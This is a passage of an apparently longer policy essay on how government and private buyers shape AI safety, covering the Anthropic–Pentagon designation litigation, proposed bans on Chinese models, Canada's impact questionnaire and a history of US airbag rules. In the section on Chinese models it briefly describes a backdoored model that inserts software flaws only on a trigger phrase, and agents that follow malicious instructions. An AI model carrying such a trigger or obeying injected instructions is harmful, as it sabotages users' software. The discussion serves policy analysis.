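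Dario Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. That is partly a claim about measurement, and a contract could in principle have specified the reliability required. If the limit were one misidentified target in 10,000, then by the 3/*n* rule Claude would need to complete about 30,000 trials without an error, under conditions resembling a war, to show that it met the limit. Anthropic also objected to surveillance, because it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. A more accurate model wouldn't remove that concern.

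On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

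Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude |
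| Effect | Blocks the ban across government and the order to contractors to cut all ties | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless a court changes one of the rulings, civilian agencies can buy Claude, while the Pentagon can keep it out of its own work.

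### What a buyer can reasonably demand

The Pentagon's best argument is that it can't plan an operation around a tool that might refuse to work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. On this view, a safeguard against misuse could also cause the tool to fail during an operation.

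Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found little evidence for this fear in Anthropic's case. The company could not access Claude once the government had deployed it, and the government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That doesn't fully address the concerns of Katsas, who also worried about how Anthropic might design the model. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear changes that would stop Claude from doing work the contract allowed.

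But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by buying from another supplier, which would have protected military operations without making an example of Anthropic. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The Yale Journal on Regulation contrasts ordinary procurement channels with the rarely used law the department invoked.

It would also have put much less pressure on the company. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Hegseth's power over the company therefore came mostly from controlling what other buyers did. If Lin's ruling stands, a future defence secretary will have less of that power, though contractors still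 can't use Claude for the Pentagon's own work.

Competition between developers also helped the buyer. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the designation, and said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If every leading developer had refused to sell without enforceable limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept those limits or use weaker models. But each developer could win the business by being more flexible, so they faced something close to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Anthropic was put at a disadvantage by moving first on a safeguard that many of its rivals' staff supported. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side in their personal capacities.

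Anthropic's concessions applied to military use and did not change the commercial version of Claude. A separate version can thus keep a buyer's demands, whether for weaker or stronger safeguards, from affecting the product other customers use. An agency may also need a separate version to do its work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose work involves dangerous diseases, and Anthropic arranged more suitable access.

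### Does excluding Chinese models replace a safety test?

Other federal buyers may soon have to reject models because of where they come from. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The report's 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and evaluating Chinese models systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

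In its report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalls that small carriers kept buying equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE after a congressional warning in 2012, because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs want to avoid repeating this. A purchasing ban now would cost less than a removal programme later, which is a reasonable argument for acting before every risk has been measured.

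The ban would be a poor substitute for a safety test, though, because it would exclude Chinese models with excellent results and could allow American models with terrible ones. GPT-6 Astra's conduct in AISI's simulations wouldn't count against it under the ban. A Chinese developer would also gain nothing by making its model safer, as with insurers' absolute exclusions. A 2025 bill to list AI systems shaped by foreign adversaries had the same feature. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a company could leave the list by showing that it had freed itself from the adversary's influence.

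Supporters of a ban can reply that tests miss some of the danger. According to the report, Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Suppose someone trained a model to insert a flaw into software only when a particular phrase appears. The model could pass 10,000 tests if none of them used the phrase. A buyer with good reason to distrust the developer can't remove that risk by testing more, so the model's origin is relevant evidence. But a disloyal employee or tampered training data could introduce the same flaw into an American model, and a rule about origin would miss it.

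When tests reveal a difference, a buyer can set the same pass mark for every system. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a think-tank report's finding that agents based on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Suppose the rates were 12% and 1%. A 5% limit would exclude DeepSeek's agents now, but it would admit a later version that met the limit and exclude any American agent that exceeded it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) also argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones.

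A ban would also require a way to determine a model's origin, which isn't always obvious. A company can download a model, retrain it and sell it under a new name. If an American company retrains a Chinese model on its own data, an agency has to decide whether the result is still Chinese and how much retraining would change the answer. The chairs therefore also recommend a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists a product's components. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the investigation examined the models' data and training as well as their origin.

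Current purchasing rules leave gaps that the ban might close. The December 2025 memo doesn't require its contract terms for models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence, and it excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administration. An agency can ask a vendor whether training took place abroad, but doesn't have to. The ban would not address misuse by outsiders, who aren't bound by American purchasing rules. For example, the foreword cites reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model in breaches of South Korean banks.

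The chairs asked for both evaluation and exclusion, so they don't appear to consider one a replacement for the other. But if agencies must exclude a Chinese model whatever its results, evaluating it doesn't affect what they buy. Running the same tests on American models would be more useful.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government has had something closer to a complete metric since it issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Before a department uses software to make or support certain decisions about people, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system in one of four levels, from Level I (up to 25% of the maximum) to Level IV (above 75%). At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Requirements for outside review also become stricter at higher levels.

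The department gets a 15% reduction in the system's raw score if it scores at least 80% on questions about how it manages the risks. The reduction would move a system with a raw score of 55% from Level III to Level II, which allows fully automated decisions. A department that wants full automation therefore has a reason to improve its safeguards, but also to rate them generously, because it completes the form itself.

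Canada set these numbers without waiting for the industry to agree, because it was regulating its own departments. But the score depends mostly on how a department uses a system and whom the decisions affect. Two models that behave very differently could get the same score if a department used them for the same task, so the score gives a frontier developer little reason to change a model before selling it to other buyers.

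### What private buyers have obtained

Companies usually begin with a security questionnaire that asks a supplier how it stores data, who can see it and what happens after a breach. A large customer may also demand an outside audit. These requests have changed how frontier developers handle customers' information. In March 2023, after criticism from its users, OpenAI stopped training on data that businesses sent through its API unless they opted in. That August it launched ChatGPT Enterprise with a similar promise, encryption and an independent security audit. OpenAI could still train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. As with a separate version of a product, OpenAI could offer business customers different terms without extending them to everyone, which would have meant giving up much more data.

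A certificate can save buyers and sellers from repeating the same questions. The main one for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. A company writes an AI policy, assesses its risks, chooses controls and checks whether they work. An outside auditor examines this process and returns for regular checks. Like Europe's first AI Act standard, ISO/IEC 42001 covers the company's process and sets no limit on what a model may do. AIUC-1, the certificate linked to insurance, goes further by including test attacks on the AI system itself.

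Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, 16 months after it published its first safety framework. Getting certified probably led Anthropic to document its practices more carefully, and customers could then ask its rivals for the same certification. There is little sign that certification changed which models Anthropic released or which safeguards they had.

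Private buyers also wait for each other. Suppose a good test of a model costs $500,000. A customer that spends $100,000 a year on the model won't pay for the test on its own, although 200 such customers could split the bill for $2,500 each. Each would prefer the others to pay, since the developer's resulting improvements would reach everyone who uses the same version. A very large customer could pay for the whole test, but its competitors would then get the safety improvements for free.

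The House investigation suggests that price often matters more to buyers than safety. American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The investigation's examples, Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, are technically skilled firms, and the committees reviewed internal evaluation records as well as the companies' written answers. Business customers did get OpenAI to stop training on their data by default, so Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies was too sweeping when he told Smalley that cost-driven companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues". But those customers were protecting their own secrets, and they have much less reason to pay for a test of whether a model attacks third parties.

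## How the American dispute over car airbags ended

An airbag protects the people in the car, so car buyers had a better reason to pay for airbags than AI customers have to pay for tests of attacks on third parties. Even so, the US government first proposed airbags in July 1969 and did not require them in every new passenger car until September 1997, 28 years later. Insurers, courts and a federal buyer all intervened during those years, and some early airbags killed children.

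### A deadline that kept moving

A 1966 law required the Department of Transportation to write car safety standards in "objective terms". The department's first rule on protecting people in a crash, Standard 208, required seat belts. Only 20% to 30% of people used lap belts, and 1% to 5% used lap and shoulder belts together, according to *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a ruling on a later version of the standard by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Because so few people wore belts, the department turned to passive restraints, which work without the occupant doing anything. These included airbags, which inflate when a sensor detects a crash, and automatic seat belts fixed to the door.

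The Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) mentions about 60 rulemaking notices up to that point. The main decisions were these.

| Government decision | Start date for passive restraints | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July 1969 proposal | January 1972 | Officials postponed it after industry comments |
| November 1970 rule | July 1973 for front seats | Officials moved it to August 1973, then 1975, then 1976 |
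| December 1976 decision | None | A new transportation secretary reversed the decision within months |
| 1977 rule | Model years 1982 to 1984 | The Reagan administration delayed it, then withdrew it in October 1981 |
| July 1984 rule | Model years 1987 to 1990 | It took effect |
| December 1991 law | September 1996 to September 1998, airbags only | It took effect |

*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) recounts that Ford and General Motors (GM) helped develop airbags but turned against rules requiring passive restraints. Martin Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that supported airbags, and a research institute funded by insurers backed the book. But the court record also shows that GM was enthusiastic early on, planning in 1970 to make passive protection standard on all its 1975 cars.

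Manufacturers objected to the cost of airbags, questioned their reliability and feared lawsuits if one went off by accident. In 1970 Ford proposed an alternative, an "ignition interlock" that would stop a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. The government accepted it as a temporary option, and most manufacturers chose it for their 1974 models. Drivers hated it, and *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reports that many disconnected the wires. Congress banned interlock requirements in 1974 and gave itself the power to veto future passive restraint rules.

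The industry had asked for the interlock, but the regulator took much of the blame and became more cautious. In December 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible, but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars instead. His successor, Brock Adams, considered the trial unnecessary and issued the 1977 rule.

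### The crash, the dummy and the number

To test a car under Standard 208, engineers ran it head-on into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour with instrumented dummies inside. The dummies' readings had to stay below set limits. The best known of these is the limit on the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which combines how violently the head slows down with how long that lasts:

HIC = *T* × *A*^2.5

*A* is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), over an interval of *T* seconds. The tester uses the interval that gives the highest score, and a car failed if that score was above 1,000. An average of 100 g for a hundredth of a second gives 1,000 (0.01 × 100,000), while 50 g for 0.036 seconds gives about 640. Because of the exponent, 20% more acceleration raises the score by 58%.

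Manufacturers certified their own cars, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, could repeat the test and seek penalties. On paper, the standard had all five parts of a safety metric by the early 1970s.

### Why the court rejected the dummy

Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers challenged the standard in court. They argued that NHTSA could require only devices that were already fully developed. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because Congress had wanted to push the industry into developing safer technology.

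But the court rejected the test dummy because its description was too loose. NHTSA had taken the description from the Society of Automotive Engineers, an industry standards body. It allowed the neck to be stiff or flexible, allowed chests that responded differently to the same blow, and left too much about the head unspecified. If one acceptable dummy recorded 20% more head acceleration than another, a car that scored 700 with the lower-reading dummy would score about 1,100 with the other and fail. A car could therefore pass the manufacturer's test and then fail the government's.

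NHTSA called the specifications the best available, although the engineers' subcommittee considered them only a guide. The agency also promised to disregard a failed government test if the manufacturer had properly passed its own and the dummies had caused the different results. The court called this promise "illusory" because officials would still have to judge the cause. It held that an objective test must produce identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must be determined by instruments rather than opinions.

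Judge William Miller dissented. He thought that "objective" meant only "measurable" and that the agency could make the industry help develop the test. He feared that the ruling would postpone airbags indefinitely.

The repair took much less time than that. According to a later NHTSA paper by Rhule, the agency developed new specifications and in 1973 created Part 572, a separate part of the federal regulations for test dummies. The first dummy was based on one that GM had developed, so a manufacturer supplied much of the measuring instrument while the government still set the pass mark. Part 572 came about two years before the August 1975 deadline, so the dummy doesn't explain most of the later delay.

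The ruling may have had a larger indirect effect. Mashaw and Harfst argue in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that "devastating losses" in court helped drive NHTSA away from writing rules and towards recalling defective cars. The court's insistence on a repeatable test protected manufacturers from arbitrary penalties, but it also made it harder for the regulator to move first.

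### How manufacturers weakened the 1977 rule

The 1977 rule let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA expected airbags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached.

This choice reduced the number of lives the rule was expected to save. In 1980 NHTSA had estimated that passive restraints would eventually save 9,000 lives a year. Its new estimate, according to Albaum, was between 750 and 7,500. The agency put the cost at about $1 billion a year, which is roughly $110,000 per life saved at the old estimate and $1.3 million at the bottom of the new range. GM and Chrysler then suggested that the rule offered too little for its cost, which they had helped to make true by choosing the weakest device it allowed.

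Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA when it issued the rule, complained that the government was letting car companies decide the matter by offering a bad system. But the industry was in serious financial trouble, and GM put the price of an airbag at $1,100 per car. Two economic analyses favoured some form of automatic protection. Richard Arnould and Henry Grabowski found large benefits from automatic belts but essentially none from airbags, because of their price. William Nordhaus, whose work a group of insurers supported, estimated that the standard would bring net benefits of $2.5 billion.

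Raymond Peck, NHTSA's new head, withdrew the rule in October 1981. He later told Congress that his staff considered the standard "dumb" but expected there would be no airbags without it.

### What the insurers won in court

The car insurer State Farm and an insurers' association sued. On June 24, 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts didn't work, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. Five also thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly, because a driver who reattached one would stay protected on later trips without doing anything more. The Court described the industry's campaign against airbags as "the regulatory equivalent of war", in a passage that Abeles and colleagues quote.

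The Court held that an agency withdrawing a rule must explain itself more fully than one that never acted, though it didn't order anyone to install airbags. The 1977 rule therefore gave the insurers something to defend, even though its deadlines had never arrived. If NHTSA had spent the 1970s waiting for a consensus, State Farm would have had a much weaker case.

### The 1984 rule and its escape clause

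Elizabeth Dole, the new transportation secretary, issued another rule on July 11, 1984. Manufacturers had to fit passive restraints in 10% of their cars for the 1987 model year, 25% for 1988, 40% for 1989 and all of them for 1990. A car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars during the phase-in. A company that built a million cars for 1987 could comply by fitting automatic belts in 100,000 of them or airbags in about 67,000.

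Dole rejected a requirement for airbags alone. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *Geier v. American Honda*, she worried that people who disliked airbags would disable them and that owners might not pay to replace one after a crash. Manufacturers had done little work on airbags for small cars, where an inflating bag could injure an unbelted child. She also thought that widespread use of both devices was the only way to find out which worked better.

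The rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the US population passed seat belt laws before April 1, 1989. Car companies campaigned for such laws, but many of the resulting laws didn't meet the federal criteria, and the rule survived. The escape clause still helped raise belt use from about 14% in 1984 to nearly half by 1990, because the industry could try to avoid the rule only by promoting belt laws.

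### Insurers and the government buy cars

Some buyers had already tried to create demand. In 1972 Ford began delivering 200 cars with passenger airbags to the insurer Allstate for a joint trial. GM sold airbags as an option on some 1974–76 models, with little success.

Peck, who had withdrawn the rule, also started the most important purchase. Ford still had an idle pilot plant, and Peck worked with the company on a plan for the government to buy 5,000 compact cars with driver-side airbags. The government announced the plan in April 1983, and Ford was the only bidder. In *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), GAO, Congress's audit office, put the extra cost at $1,050 per car, or about $5.3 million in all. When the cars arrived, Dole said in *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985) that she hoped the order would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to everyone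 and private companies to buy them.

Several insurers bought Ford Tempos with airbags. Travelers ordered more than 1,000, and Allstate, State Farm and USAA bought fewer. The government ordered 1,500 more for $12 million in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

*Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) counted 167 crashes in which airbags inflated in these Tempos and in 539 converted police cars. None of the drivers had severe or critical injuries, and Roberts knew of no bag that had failed to work as designed. By the 3/*n* rule, 167 successes rule out only failure rates above about 1.8%. GAO had correctly warned that the projects were too small to prove how many injuries or deaths airbags prevented. But the projects showed that a manufacturer could build airbags in quantity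 and that ordinary drivers would accept them.

Insurers were slower to reward safety through prices. At a 1981 hearing, Nationwide said it gave discounts for airbags, but State Farm said it would base any discount on its own claims experience, which was limited because so few cars had airbags. Insurers that cover AI similarly have little claims experience with untested safeguards.

### Why manufacturers finally switched

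The 1984 rule required passive restraints in every 1990 car, but manufacturers could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags. Abeles and colleagues report that the three big American companies went from just over 400,000 airbag cars in 1989 to nearly two million in 1990, with Chrysler and Ford moving faster than GM. American companies had airbags in a third of their 1990 models, against 6% for Japanese manufacturers. By the 1992 model year, the Japanese companies had overtaken them, 54% to 49.5%.

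A widely reported accident on March 12, 1990, helped end the dispute. Two Chrysler LeBarons collided in Virginia, and both drivers walked away with minor injuries. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* calls it the first recorded collision in which an airbag protected each driver.

The Mercatus Center (1998), an American research centre that generally favours markets over regulation, argues that manufacturers chose airbags because buyers preferred them to automatic belts, which they found awkward. That seems right about the choice of device, but the rule had removed the cheaper option of fitting only an ordinary belt. A company had to spend money on either a device that customers disliked or one it could advertise. The rule also ensured that the company's rivals faced a similar expense, an assurance GM didn't have in the 1970s.

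Congress required airbags in December 1991, when they were already spreading quickly. The law covered 95% of each company's passenger cars from September 1996, all of them a year later, and light trucks by September 1998. It mainly ended the option of automatic belts and brought airbags to passenger seats and vehicles that might otherwise have got them later.

### How much each party contributed

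The insurers' lawsuit was probably the most important outside intervention. Without it, the 1981 withdrawal would have stood, and Dole would have had no court order to answer. But the lawsuit depended on a rule that regulators had already written.

The federal purchase was much smaller, at less than a tenth of one percent of a year's car sales. It mattered because airbag suppliers were leaving the business for lack of orders, and it gave Ford a reason to restart production. The purchase helped bring airbags to an ordinary compact. They would probably have reached some luxury cars anyway, since Mercedes-Benz had announced airbags for the American market in January 1983, before the government announced its plan.

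Published crash ratings came too late to explain much of the switch. NHTSA had released results from tests at 35 miles per hour since the 1979 model year, but it introduced its simple star ratings only for 1994 models, after Congress had required airbags. The insurers' institute began its own frontal crash ratings in 1995. These ratings probably did more to improve cars that already met the legal minimum than to cause the switch. A crash at 35 miles per hour involves about 36% more energy than one at 30, the speed of the legal test, so a manufacturer could earn a better rating by exceeding the legal requirement. NHTSA could reuse the dummy and the HIC in its ratings, which made the earlier work on the test more valuable.

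Lawsuits by injured drivers did less to end the dispute than they might have. The Insurance Journal (2000) reports that the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against a woman who had sued Honda because her 1987 Accord had no airbag. The federal rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, so a state court couldn't hold Honda liable for leaving out the airbag. A permissive federal rule on AI could similarly protect developers from liability in state courts.

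### Lives saved and the cost of delay

NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 people by August 2003. Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004) cites a slightly later government figure. By 2017, NHTSA's estimate for frontal airbags had passed 50,000.

The harm from the delay is harder to estimate. The 1977 rule would have equipped all new cars by the 1984 model year, six years before the 1984 rule did. If every step of adoption had come six years earlier, the country would eventually have gained six more years of the full benefit. The table multiplies different estimates of that yearly benefit by six.

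| Basis for the estimate | Lives saved per year | Lives lost to a six-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's 1977 forecast | 12,000 | 72,000 |
| NHTSA's 1980 forecast | 9,000 | 54,000 |
| NHTSA's 1981 forecast | 750 to 7,500 | 4,500 to 45,000 |
| NHTSA's estimate for frontal airbags in 2017 | About 2,800 | About 17,000 |

The first two forecasts assumed that manufacturers would install far more airbags than they planned to. The 2017 figure is probably too low for the 1980s, because most people now wear belts and airbags therefore prevent fewer deaths. The delay seems likely to have led to more than 10,000 deaths, but the number might have been much lower if most manufacturers had met the 1977 rule with belts that people detached. The delay would be about 14 years if counted from the August 1975 deadline instead.

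### The children killed by early airbags

Airbags also killed people, often in minor collisions they would otherwise have survived. In a law review article, Mudgett put the toll at one death for every thirty lives saved. Many of the dead were children, and others were short women who sat close to the steering wheel. NHTSA counted more than 290 airbag deaths in low-speed crashes from 1990 to 2008. Most of the victims were unbelted or improperly restrained.

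The standard's crash test contributed to these deaths. It used a dummy the size of an average man and required the car to protect it without a belt at 30 miles per hour. An airbag that could stop a body that size had to inflate quickly and forcefully, which made it dangerous to a child near the dashboard. A manufacturer could meet every limit without learning how its airbag affected a smaller person.

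People had known of the danger to children for decades. In the 1972 case, the airbag developer Eaton expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future". Ford gave the risk to out-of-position children as one reason for its delays in producing airbags, and Dole mentioned the risk in 1984. Experience with the federal Tempos couldn't have revealed the danger because they had airbags only on the driver's side.

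This is strong evidence for those who warned against committing to a design too soon. The 1991 law required airbags specifically, so manufacturers could no longer avoid the danger by using something else. But two decades of delay hadn't solved the problem, and further delay would have helped only if someone had used the time to test airbags with child-sized dummies and acted on the results.

Congress ordered a correction in 1998, and in 2000 NHTSA issued a rule with new tests and injury limits and dummies of several sizes. The rule lowered the top speed for the unbelted barrier test to 25 miles per hour. NHTSA's test manual, *Occupant Crash Protection*, has separate calibration procedures for dummies representing a 12-month-old, a three-year-old and a six-year-old. Manufacturers could now use less forceful bags, or sensors that switch a bag off when a child is in the seat.

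### Where the comparison with AI fails

Car crashes are common enough that regulators could estimate how many deaths a device might prevent and later check whether it did. In 1982, 46,300 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents. Even the child deaths, a rare side effect of airbags, became visible within a few years. An AI regulator can't wait for catastrophes to produce a similar record.

Engineers can also repeat a crash much more exactly than evaluators can repeat a test of an AI agent. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. AISI could specify that wording, just as NHTSA specified the dummy's neck, but the same model can still act differently when the same test is run twice. A court that applied the 1972 definition strictly would reject such a test. A legislature writing an AI law could prevent that by defining an objective test as one that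 gives similar rates of the measured behavior over many runs.

Cars also changed slowly enough for the test to remain useful. NHTSA lost in court in 1972, specified a better dummy in 1973 and could still use it on the cars it had wanted to regulate. The 30-mile-per-hour barrier crash test remained in use into the 1990s. AI tests become too easy much faster, so an AI regulator that lost a year in court might have to design a new test as well as fix the old one.
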